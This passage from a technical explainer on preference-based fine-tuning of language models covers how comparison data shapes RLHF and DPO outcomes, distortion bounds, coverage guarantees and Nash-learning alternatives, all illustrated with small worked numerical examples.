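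In a small example from the paper, three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-duplicate of the third response is added at (0.9,1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Together the two weigh 0.42, only slightly more than the original's 0.375 before the addition, and the other two weights barely change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit meets their requirement.

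The repair makes the outcome stable but not necessarily right. If A, B and C occupy equal regions, each gets a weight of 1/3 however many wordings the pool contains, so B wins both before and after the extra wording of C is added. If C's region is smaller than 2/9 of the space, A wins both times. The outcome now depends on the geometry the developer chooses rather than on which wordings happened to be sampled.

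The repair mainly requires the developer to specify this geometry, which consists of the space of possible responses and a distance within it. In practice, this means turning each text into a vector with an embedding model. People's rewards must also change only gradually with that distance, which seems doubtful for cases like two medical answers that differ by one digit in the dose. The theory also assumes enough judgements of every pair to estimate its preference probability, but in many datasets each response appears in only one comparison.

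Procaccia and colleagues relaxed this last assumption in a test with descriptions of Paris. They used gpt-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest on the original data, but art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted version's rewards hardly changed. The researchers treated the response space as a unit cube in the embedding space. Most of that cube presumably corresponds to no text, but other choices gave similar results. The raters and duplicates were artificial, and the researchers say the test is not evidence of how common the problem is.

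### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how far a method can fall short of the best average utility. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))). Here β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. It measures how reliably people choose what they value more. The distortion of a method is the ratio

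(best average utility of any permitted policy) / (average utility of the trained policy)

for the worst possible population, given unlimited comparisons. The permitted policies are those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, and a distortion of 1 is perfect.

If each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

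D is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large, so the worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable. Their choices show which response they prefer but not by how much. If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is 2.34.

The proof uses a case where comparisons cannot identify the best response among many. At β = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of people assign a utility of 1 to one special response and 0 to the rest, while everyone else assigns 0 to the special response and 0.01 to each of the others. Raters then split 50–50 on every pair, so the data do not show which response is special, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

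Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning, a method for finding a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. DPO has the same bounds as RLHF.

| Method | Conditions | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Any μ, any KL limit | D(β), the best possible |
| RLHF | No KL limit, independent draws from μ | At least about β for large β; at most D(β)² |
| RLHF | KL limit, independent draws from μ | Can grow exponentially with β |
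| RLHF | Members of a pair drawn jointly | No bound |

The upper bounds rest on one inequality. Write U for average utility and ℓ for (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and β. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. It follows that

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)).

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side of the inequality is then at least zero, so the best policy's utility is at most D(β) = 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. RLHF without a KL limit chooses the response with the highest win rate against μ, which may not beat the best response directly. The proof therefore compares both responses with μ, and each comparison weakens the bound by a factor of up to D(β). The resulting upper bound is D(β)², which is 5.5 at β = 4.6.

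### What a KL limit and paired sampling change

A KL limit makes things worse because it can force RLHF to choose between responses that raters rarely compared with each other. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, a, b and c; the numbers here follow their construction with β = 10. Nearly everyone has a utility of 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. Three people in 10,000 have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the others. The average utility of a is therefore about 0.1, and b's is 0.0003.

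Suppose c is about 22,000 times as common in μ as either a or b, so that raters see a and b almost exclusively against c. Both nearly always lose, but the few raters who strongly like b lift its win rate against c to 0.035%, compared with 0.027% for a. When a and b are compared directly, raters prefer a 73% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to matter, so b gets the higher reward. Without a KL limit this would be harmless, because c has the highest reward. But suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between a and b, with practically nothing on c, and the permitted divergence is log 2. The policy can then move all its probability to a or to b, but not to c. RLHF moves it to b, which gives about 1/330 of the average utility of a.

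Duplicates can cause the same failure. Gölz and colleagues note that sampling uniformly from a pool with many copies of c would have the same effect as an uneven μ.

Independent draws from μ at least give every response the same mix of opponents. If the members of a pair are drawn jointly, different responses can face different opponents, and the reward model has to rank responses through chains of comparisons. For example, raters might see almost only neighbouring responses in a long chain. Each step along the chain leaves most people unaffected. Of the rest, 90% lose 0.1 in utility and 10% gain 1. Average utility rises, but with β = 10, 66% of the affected people's judgements favour the earlier response. The reward model combines these judgements and ranks the first response highest, even though every step away from it raises average utility. Such a chain can start with a response that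 benefits almost nobody and can be as long as we like, so the ratio of the last response's average benefit to the first's has no upper limit.

Gölz and colleagues see a related risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models from users' comparisons of their answers, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under joint sampling because it uses each pair's preference probability directly. With unlimited data, how often each pair appears does not matter.

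### Matching the comparisons to the reference policy

In the KL example, μ consists almost entirely of c, which the reference policy almost never produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when μ and the reference policy are the same, as in the textbook pipeline. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the original team, took up the question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between μ and the reference policy and isn't inherent to RLHF.

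Oko and colleagues' result applies to RLHF with reward clipping, in which the developer caps the fitted rewards before training the policy. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under μ and under the reference policy. In a regime of KL strength they call representative, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to β · B, up to logarithmic factors. When μ and the reference policy match, the distortion is of order β, so RLHF does as well as Nash learning up to a constant factor.

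The two papers' results are compatible because the exponential bound applies to unclipped rewards and allows any mismatch, while the newer bound assumes clipping and depends on the size of the mismatch. In the example with a, b and c, the developer could have improved the result by changing either the comparisons or the clipping. If the developer had drawn the comparisons from the reference policy, half of all pairs would have set a against b, and a would have won clearly. If the developer had kept the same comparisons but clipped the rewards tightly enough to score a and b equally, the policy would have stayed evenly split between them and kept about half of the available utility.

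The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. An extreme mismatch may not be unusual for long responses, though, because the ratio compares the probabilities of whole responses and its logarithm adds up over tokens. If one model gives every token of a 500-token response a probability 10% higher than another model does, the logarithm of the ratio is about 48. A dataset written by a different model can therefore have a large B even when the two models write similar text. A worst-case bound that grows with B then guarantees little, although the actual loss may be small.

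All these bounds compare the trained policy with the best single policy for everyone, which may be poor. If half the users want only one response and the other half want only another, no single policy can achieve an average utility above 1/2, but a system that knows who is asking can achieve 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which of several known, possibly overlapping groups a user belongs to. Their version of Nash learning asymptotically achieves D(β) in every group at once, and its distortion approaches 1 in any group whose members share a favourite that the KL limit allows.

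They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and using the ratings to measure utility. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The experiment had only four options and no language model, so it cannot show how much RLHF loses in practice. A developer would need ratings of how much people value the responses to measure that loss, because comparisons alone do not reveal it.

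## Responses that were never compared

So far μ has mattered because no single reward fitted the preferences, but it can also matter when one does. We now assume that Bradley–Terry holds exactly and drop the other three premises of the invariance result one at a time: that the comparisons link all the responses, that the reward model can score each response freely, and that judgements are unlimited.

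### Groups with no comparison between them

Suppose raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, and the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 3 and 2. Unlimited judgements would show that A scores one point higher than B, and C one point higher than D. They can't determine the offset between the two pairs, because adding the same constant to the scores of C and D changes none of the fitted probabilities.

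Something else then settles the offset. If each response has its own score, every judgement raises the winner's score by as much as it lowers the loser's, so the scores of A and B always have the same sum as at the start. When all scores start at zero, A and C both end at 0.5, and B and D at −0.5. When A and B start at 2 instead, they end at 2.5 and 1.5. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.5, the policies are:

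| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 2% | 0% | 86% | 12% |
| Fitted, all scores start at 0 | 44% | 6% | 44% | 6% |
| Fitted, A and B start at 2 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0% |

The last two rows fit the judgements equally well. A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so the offset also depends on how the network generalises from one group to the other.

A few comparisons between the groups remove the ambiguity, and pairs with similar rewards are the most informative. The information one judgement gives about a reward gap is proportional to p(1 − p), so comparing A with D, which are 1 point apart, gives about four times as much information as comparing B with C, which are 3 points apart.

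Separate groups cannot form when both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ, because any two responses that μ produces can then be compared. But responses that μ never produces remain unlinked. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. Taken literally, the theorem is too strong. If the example had a fifth response, E, that raters never saw, and all scores started at zero, E's score would stay at zero. Its probability would still fall from 20% to 14%, because the other scores change and the probabilities must add up to 1.

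Generalisation can change the probability of an unseen response much more. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features are equally spaced along a line, and policies whose scores are linear in those features. Suppose raters compare only the first two responses and the second leads by 1 point. Because scores are linear, the third then leads the second by another point. At τ = 1, the policy's probabilities move from a third each to 9%, 24% and 67%, so even the response that raters preferred becomes less likely. Song and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its data. The shift towards the third response is what a developer wants if that response really is the best, and harmful otherwise.

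### A reward model that cannot represent quality

Let the true reward of a response be −(length − 5)², so that quality peaks at length 5, and let the reward model be linear in length, r = w · length. Raters compare responses with lengths from 1 to 4, all equally common in μ. Longer responses are better in this range, so the best-fitting w is about +4. If the lengths run from 6 to 9 instead, the best-fitting w is about −4.

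A policy that can produce any length from 1 to 9 will write responses of length 9 if trained to maximise the first reward, and of length 1 if trained to maximise the second. Both lengths have a true reward of −16, as bad as the worst response in either dataset. Under the first reward, a policy that starts at length 2 improves until it reaches length 5, then gets worse.

More coverage does not solve the problem. If μ is even over all lengths from 1 to 9, the two halves cancel and the slope is zero, so the policy learns nothing. With free scores, the fit matches every response's win rate, as described earlier. With a single slope it can match only one number. At the minimum of the loss,

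average of (L − L′) · [p(L ≻ L′) − σ(w · (L − L′))] = 0,

where L and L′ are the two lengths in a pair. Many different patterns of error satisfy this condition, and μ determines which one results.

A better reward model fixes the problem in this example. If the reward may also depend on the square of the length, r = a · L + b · L², comparisons among lengths 1, 2 and 3 are enough. The true gaps of 7 and 5 points give a + 3b = 7 and a + 5b = 5, so b = −1 and a = 10, and the fitted reward peaks at length 5, which no rater has seen. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) confirm more generally that with unlimited data the true reward minimises the loss, even for nonlinear reward models, as long as the model can represent that reward.

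A large neural network is far more flexible than a straight line, but it can still fit its comparisons with a simple feature that happens to track quality in them, such as length or a confident tone. The same reversal can then follow when the policy produces responses outside the range of those comparisons.

### Too few judgements

With limited data, every fitted reward contains some error. If two responses are equally good and raters compare them n times, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of about 2/√n, or 0.2 for 100 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000.

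These errors average out to zero, but optimisation favours responses whose errors are positive. If raters compare each of 100 equally good responses 100 times with the same rival of known quality, the one that looks best will seem about 0.5 points better than it is. At τ = 0.1, that makes it about 150 times as probable as an equally good response with an accurate score. With 10,000 judgements each, the error is about 0.05 points, which makes the response 1.7 times as probable. If half the responses have 100 judgements each and the other half have 10,000, the one that looks best will almost certainly come from the half with fewer judgements.

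Collecting more comparisons of the wrong kind does not help, as an example from Zhu and colleagues shows. Suppose we name its two features, so that a joke makes a response 1 point worse and a worked example makes it 0.1 points better. Raters compare a response that has both with one that has only the joke, thousands of times, but they compare the joke alone with a response that has neither feature only once. There is a 27% chance that they pick the joke in that one comparison. If they do, the reward model scores jokes as an improvement, and the policy that maximises its reward produces a response with a joke. The best response, which has the worked example and no joke, is 1 point better than that response. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 however often raters repeat the first comparison.

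### What coverage guarantees

Coverage is the extent to which the comparisons include the responses that the trained policy will produce. Zhu and colleagues define it for rewards that are linear in some known features φ(y), such as the values in a network's last layer. They first compute a matrix that records how much the compared responses differ in each direction of the feature space:

Σ = average of (φ(y) − φ(y′))(φ(y) − φ(y′))ᵀ over the compared pairs.

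For a policy π, let x be its average feature vector minus that of a fixed baseline response. The concentrability coefficient is

C(π) = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

C is small if the compared pairs differ a lot in the directions that distinguish π from the baseline, and large if they hardly differ there. In the joke example, with 10,000 comparisons and the plain response as baseline, C is about 1 for the response with only the worked example and about 100 for the response with both features. Raters never saw the response with only the worked example, which is the best one, but the data still cover it well because the thousands of comparisons between "both" and "joke only" isolate the effect of the worked example.

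Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means valuing each policy at the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data:

pessimistic value(π) = estimated value(π) − width · C(π).

The width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For the response with both features, the growth of C cancels this, so the deduction never disappears. A pessimistic learner therefore ends up choosing the worked example without the joke. In general, with d features and n comparisons, its shortfall from the best policy π* is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

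constant · C(π*) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The bound depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy, so poor coverage of bad responses does not weaken it. If the best policy is poorly covered, the same bound holds relative to any well-covered policy, and the learner does nearly as well as that policy. In the worst case, no method can improve on the C · √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the true reward to be linear in the features, so it does not apply to the length example. Its constant also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

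Nobody can apply this method directly to a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a practical substitute, but it keeps the policy near the data only if the reference policy resembles μ.

### Why DPO needs wider coverage than RLHF

Another way to measure coverage is to compare probabilities directly. Song and colleagues say that a comparison distribution μ has global coverage if π(y)/μ(y) is at most some constant C for every response y and every policy π. Since a policy may always give the same response, μ must produce every response with probability at least 1/C. This is impractical for text, because a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half under μ already requires a C above 10³⁰. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

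Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF with a separate reward model. Their proof sets μ equal to the reference policy. Suppose this policy produces only two of three possible responses. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of those two and does not constrain the probability of the third. Even if DPO's implicit reward for each of the first two is within 0.01 of the true reward, at τ = 0.1 about 10% of the probability can go to the third. The KL divergence is then infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could be very large.

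RLHF avoids this because it measures the penalty on responses that the current policy generates, so any probability on the third response incurs the charge. If the fitted rewards lie between −R and R, moving from the reference policy to the optimum can gain at most 2R in reward, and the penalty cannot exceed the gain:

τ · KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R.

The policy therefore stays within a KL divergence of 2R/τ from the reference policy, and the reward needs to be accurate only for policies in that region. This guarantee may still be weak. With R = 5 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 100, which lets the policy put all its probability on a response that the reference policy produces once in 10⁴³ attempts.

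This result is consistent with the equivalence between DPO and RLHF described earlier. Song and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only if the implicit rewards are accurate for every response, and supervised training can be expected to make them accurate only for responses like those in the data.

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), one proposed repair for DPO, trains on the same pairs but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. On summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged HyPO's output better than the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. The KL divergence from the reference policy was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Since both methods used the same comparisons, part of DPO's weakness comes from its penalty rather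 than its data.

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy can help more than collecting further ones from the initial policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compare a learner that uses only pairs from the initial policy with one that repeatedly collects new pairs from its current policy. If C measures how well the initial policy covers the target and ε is the permitted error, the first learner needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case and the second about C · log(1/ε). Cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the number of comparisons the first learner needs by 100, but adds only a fixed number for the second. In the first learner's worst case, the target policy spreads probability almost evenly over many responses while the initial policy puts nearly all of it on one of them, so the others rarely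 appear in its comparisons. Both results assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the target.

A developer can get much of this benefit without many rounds. Kim and colleagues construct a sampler that chooses pairs in advance so that they differ along every direction in feature space. They prove that the sampler needs only two rounds and does not depend on the initial policy's coverage.

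### Experiments that change the pairs

Experiments support the view that the choice of pairs matters, but they disagree about which pairs are best.

Pan and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning only) on about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the researchers varied either the preferred or the rejected response while holding the other fixed. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a language model and corrected for answer length. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

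| Preferred response | Rejected response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred responses raised the score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected ones shifted it by at most 2.9. A smaller dataset showed the same pattern. Varying only the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, with the preferred ones held fixed, moved the score by about 1 point.

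Imitation explains much of this result, though it looks like evidence that the data must cover good responses. Pan and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the best responses, without comparisons, and it scored 35.8. DPO with those responses as winners and the model's own as losers scored 37.6. Changing the pairs in this way changes both the texts from which the model learns to write and what it learns about preferences.

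Their theory makes the problem clearer. Suppose a developer draws preferred responses from one distribution, π_w, and rejected ones independently from another, π_l. Response y then beats y′ in proportion to π_w(y) · π_l(y′), and loses in proportion to π_w(y′) · π_l(y). These odds fit Bradley–Terry exactly, with a reward of log(π_w(y)/π_l(y)), so DPO converges to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/τ).

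If the preferred responses come from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model, a phrase that the strong model uses ten times as often gets a reward of log 10, or about 2.3 points, whether or not people like it.

Two experiments varied how many responses came from the model being trained. When Pan and colleagues used the model's own responses as the rejected ones in 10% of pairs, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality preferred responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% did not improve the score further. With the high-quality responses, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 2 points.

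*AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, collected four responses to each instruction from the same Tulu model and four from other models. Every version of the dataset had four pairs per instruction and the same distribution of quality gaps. Pairing each outside response with one of the model's own worked best. It scored 1.38 points higher than using only pairs of outside responses and 2.56 points higher than using only pairs of the model's own, which did worst.

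A third experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO in three rounds, using a reward model in place of human raters. In one version, both responses in each pair came from the latest policy, and in the other, one came from the latest policy and one from the initial policy. After the third round, the policy trained only on the latest policy's responses beat the initial model 91.2% of the time, while the policy trained on mixed pairs beat it 89.4% of the time. Their average rewards after the second round were −3.35 and −4.09 respectively.

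For the third round, the published table gives −2.63 for pairs from the latest policy and −0.02 for mixed pairs. These numbers are probably swapped, because the paper reports that the mixed pairs stopped producing improvement, and its main results list −0.02 for ordinary DPO.

The researchers explain that the initial policy becomes too easy an opponent. If its response scores 5 reward points lower, the new policy's response wins 99.3% of the time, and a judgement carries only about 1/38 as much information about the reward gap as one between equals. The new policy then loses too rarely for the comparisons to show which of two good responses is better. This also explains why earlier bounds on the number of comparisons grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. Their algorithm replaces the opponent with a better one from time to time, so its bound grows only as a power of the range.

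The results are compatible if the opponent's quality matters and not whether its responses come from the same model. The current policy becomes better than the initial policy during training, while a response from another model may be as good as the current policy's or better, and can contain something the policy would not have written. None of these studies used human raters for the training labels, so they show how the choice of pairs affects agreement with an automated judge.

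### Candidates that are too alike

Responses from the current policy tend to be similar, and when the candidates do not differ in some respect, raters cannot show by their choices that they disagree about it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no number of comparisons between them will reveal this difference in preference. In the terms used above, Σ is then nearly zero along the direction that separates secular replies from faith-affirming ones.

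The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies written to express different values. The values varied from traditional to secular, and from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread over all four combinations. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their replies expressed secular and self-expressive values, a combination that matched 41% of the participants' scores.

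When the researchers drew four replies from a model independently, as developers usually do, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably help. So they asked the model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction did not mention any particular value.

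They then tested whether the wider range made preferences easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and built three sets of candidates: independent replies from one Llama model, the original replies from 21 models, and replies from the same Llama model under the new instruction to vary them. GPT-4o labelled the pairs as a rater who always favours one of the four values, and later judged the fine-tuned models against their originals. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets won about half the time, even though one set drew on 21 models. Those fine-tuned on the varied replies won about 70–90% of the time. This held for DPO, imitation of the preferred replies, and a form of reinforcement learning.

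A simulated rater with a single fixed taste both supplied the labels and scored the results. The experiment shows that comparing the new candidates reveals a preference that comparing the old ones did not, but it doesn't show that people like the resulting models better. The researchers used the same kind of instruction to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people. It includes 2,582 prompts with judgments from at least ten people each, so others can study disagreement directly. *CommunityBench* (2026), a later benchmark built from Reddit comments, likewise removes near-duplicates and rejects any candidate too similar to one already chosen.

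Varying the candidates also changes μ. In the A/B/C example, showing raters all three answers every time would make B the favourite, even if the model hardly ever wrote C. A developer can restore the intended μ by reweighting the comparisons, but reweighting can't help with responses that raters never saw.

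## Preference models and Nash equilibria as an alternative

A reward model depends on μ because it has to compress a table of preferences into one number per response. A preference model takes two responses and returns the probability that raters prefer the first, so it doesn't need this compression. Munos and colleagues built Nash learning, whose distortion bounds appeared earlier, on such a model.

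### Learning each pair directly

Developers train a preference model by supervised learning on recorded comparisons. As with a reward model, μ determines how much each pair counts in the loss. But a preference model can fit each pair without fitting another worse, so these weights don't matter. In the A/B/C example, with unlimited judgements, a preference model learns 60%, 60% and 95% under both choices of μ, although the reward model scored a different option highest under each.

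Munos and colleagues see a practical advantage in preference models when a developer collects comparisons in several rounds. The developer has to refit a reward model each time the policy changes the mix of responses, but can keep a preference model and add the new comparisons to it.

They claim insensitivity only for an ideal case, and each of its conditions can fail. One condition is that the data contain the pair whose preference is being predicted. Suppose raters compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Bradley–Terry would multiply the odds of A over B by the odds of B over C, which gives the wrong answer in this example. A preference model with a separate parameter for each pair learns nothing about A versus C, and a neural network's prediction depends on how it generalises from the pairs in its training data.

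The preference model must also be flexible enough. In the earlier example, where quality peaks at length 5, a crude preference model might be able to learn only how often the longer response wins. It would learn 99% from responses of lengths 1 to 4 but 1% from responses of lengths 6 to 9, the same reversal as with the linear reward model.

With limited data, μ matters again, though less. Raters prefer A to C 60% of the time, so it takes about 100 judgements of that pair to put the estimate two standard errors above one half. If C makes up 1% of μ and A and B share the rest equally, only about 1% of draws compare A with C, so the developer needs about 10,000 draws.

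The insensitivity therefore depends on having plenty of data for every pair that matters. Munos and colleagues did not test it by training on two different comparison distributions, but they did compare preference models with reward models on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. A 3-billion-parameter preference model agreed with held-out judgements about 78% of the time, and a reward model of the same size about 76%.

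### The best worst case

For two policies, write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that raters prefer a response from π to one from π′:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · p(y ≻ y′), summed over all pairs.

The Nash objective is to find the policy whose worst win rate against any opponent is highest:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Every policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy's worst-case win rate can exceed 50%. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some policy reaches 50%. If two players both use this policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

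In the A/B/C example, always answering A wins 60% of the time against B or C and 50% against A. Always answering B wins 40% against A, and an even mixture of A and B wins 45% against A, so the solution is to always answer A. The objective does not contain μ, so this holds for every μ, provided the preference model has learned the table.

Developers usually add the KL penalty here too, charging each player τ times the divergence of its own policy from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

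π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(win rate of y against π* / τ).

This is IPO's formula with the comparison distribution replaced by the policy's own responses. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium in the example gives A about 64%, B 31% and C 6%, and A's probability approaches 100% as τ shrinks. The equilibrium still depends on the reference policy. If a developer changes the initial model and uses it both to write the compared responses and as the reference, the trained policy changes even when the preference model stays the same.

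### Nash-MD

The formula has π* on both sides, so a developer has to approach it gradually. Munos and colleagues do this with Nash-MD, short for mirror descent, a family of methods that update a distribution by multiplying its probabilities. With a step size η, each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy: blend(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
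2. Compute each response's win rate against the blend.
3. Reweight the blend: π_(t+1)(y) ∝ blend(y) · exp(η · win rate of y against the blend).

The recommended step size is η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), where the round number t starts at 0. In the A/B/C example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the rounds go as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After round 1 | 37% | 60% | 3% |
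| After round 2 | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| After round 3 | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Equilibrium | 64% | 31% | 6% |

In round 1 the blend is the reference policy, so the result is the IPO policy for an even μ, which gives B the highest probability. As the opponent improves, C becomes rarer in the blend, so B's wins over C count for less and A overtakes B.

The guarantee concerns the final policy, whereas many older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all their policies approaches the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) points out that using such an average means storing and running a great many models. For Nash-MD, the divergence of the policy after T rounds from the equilibrium is at most

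KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ² · (T + 1)).

The bound is loose. At τ = 0.1 it takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, and at τ = 0.008, the value the researchers used for language models, it takes 1.25 million. In the small example, however, three rounds are enough to restore A to first place.

The theory also assumes exact updates over a list of responses, which are infeasible for text. The practical version samples one response from the current policy and another from a token-by-token blend of the current and reference policies. If the preference model favours the current policy's response, the update moves the policy towards that response. Blending token by token gives a different distribution from blending whole responses, and Munos and colleagues do not analyse the difference.

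### Small shifts among three types of rater

In an example from the same paper, each of three types of rater has one firm preference and is indifferent about every other pair.

| Type | Share of raters | Always prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | answer 2 to answer 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | answer 1 to answer 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | answer 3 to answer 2 |

The three answers form a cycle in which answer 2 beats answer 1, answer 1 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 2, each about two thirds of the time.

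Under an even μ, answers 1, 2 and 3 have win rates of 1/2 + ε/4, 1/2 − ε/4 and 1/2. A policy that maximises the fitted reward without a penalty always gives answer 1 if ε is slightly positive, and always gives answer 2 if ε is slightly negative. A small change in μ has the same effect. When the types are equally common, showing answer 3 slightly more often than the others makes the policy always give answer 1.

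The equilibrium hardly changes. Its probabilities are 1/3 + ε/2 each for answers 1 and 2, and 1/3 − ε for answer 3. At ε = 0.01, these are 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. Every answer then wins exactly half the time against the mixture.

Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of preferences. Their example supports this less strongly than it first appears to. The jump needs a vanishing KL weight. At τ = 0.1, with an even reference policy and ε = 0.01, ordinary RLHF gives the three answers about 37%, 30% and 33%. The equilibrium also doesn't represent the types in proportion to their numbers, because it balances wins and losses. When type 1 becomes rarer, answer 2 gains probability even though only type 1 favours it, and answer 3 loses probability even though type 1 has no opinion about it.

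### When the equilibrium is a single answer

The three answers share the probability only because majorities prefer them in a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when no pair is tied, the unpenalised game has a single-response equilibrium exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that this equilibrium is then unique. In the A/B/C example, the policy always gives A, even though 40% of raters prefer B. Under Bradley–Terry, the highest-reward response is also the Condorcet winner, so fully optimised RLHF and Nash learning end at the same single response. Insensitivity to μ therefore does not by itself preserve diversity.

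The equilibrium can be a single answer even when preferences among other answers form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers beat one another in a circle, but a fourth beats all three, with win rates of 53%, 52% and 51%. The equilibrium is the fourth answer alone. When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium includes only answers from the Smith set, and may leave out some of those.

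Changing the game's payoffs does not easily avoid the result. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) considers games whose payoff is a function Ψ of the preference probability. The Condorcet winner remains the solution as long as Ψ is at least Ψ(1/2) for probabilities above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) for probabilities below 1/2. Using the log-odds instead of the win rate, for example, still selects A.

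The Condorcet winner is not always the answer one would want, either. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, two of five raters rank the answers 1, 2, 3 and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 3 is the Condorcet winner, since 60% of raters prefer it to each rival. Under an even μ, the reward model favours answer 1, which everyone ranks first or second. Liu and colleagues regard the Nash solution as having better properties here, but it always picks answer 3, which two of the five raters rank last.

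Their more hopeful argument is that Condorcet winners are rare. They suppose that each rater draws a ranking at random from the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight and tends to rank responses with larger weights higher. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls as the number of responses n grows, roughly as 1/√n with three raters and as 1/n with any even number of raters. Most equilibria would therefore mix several responses.

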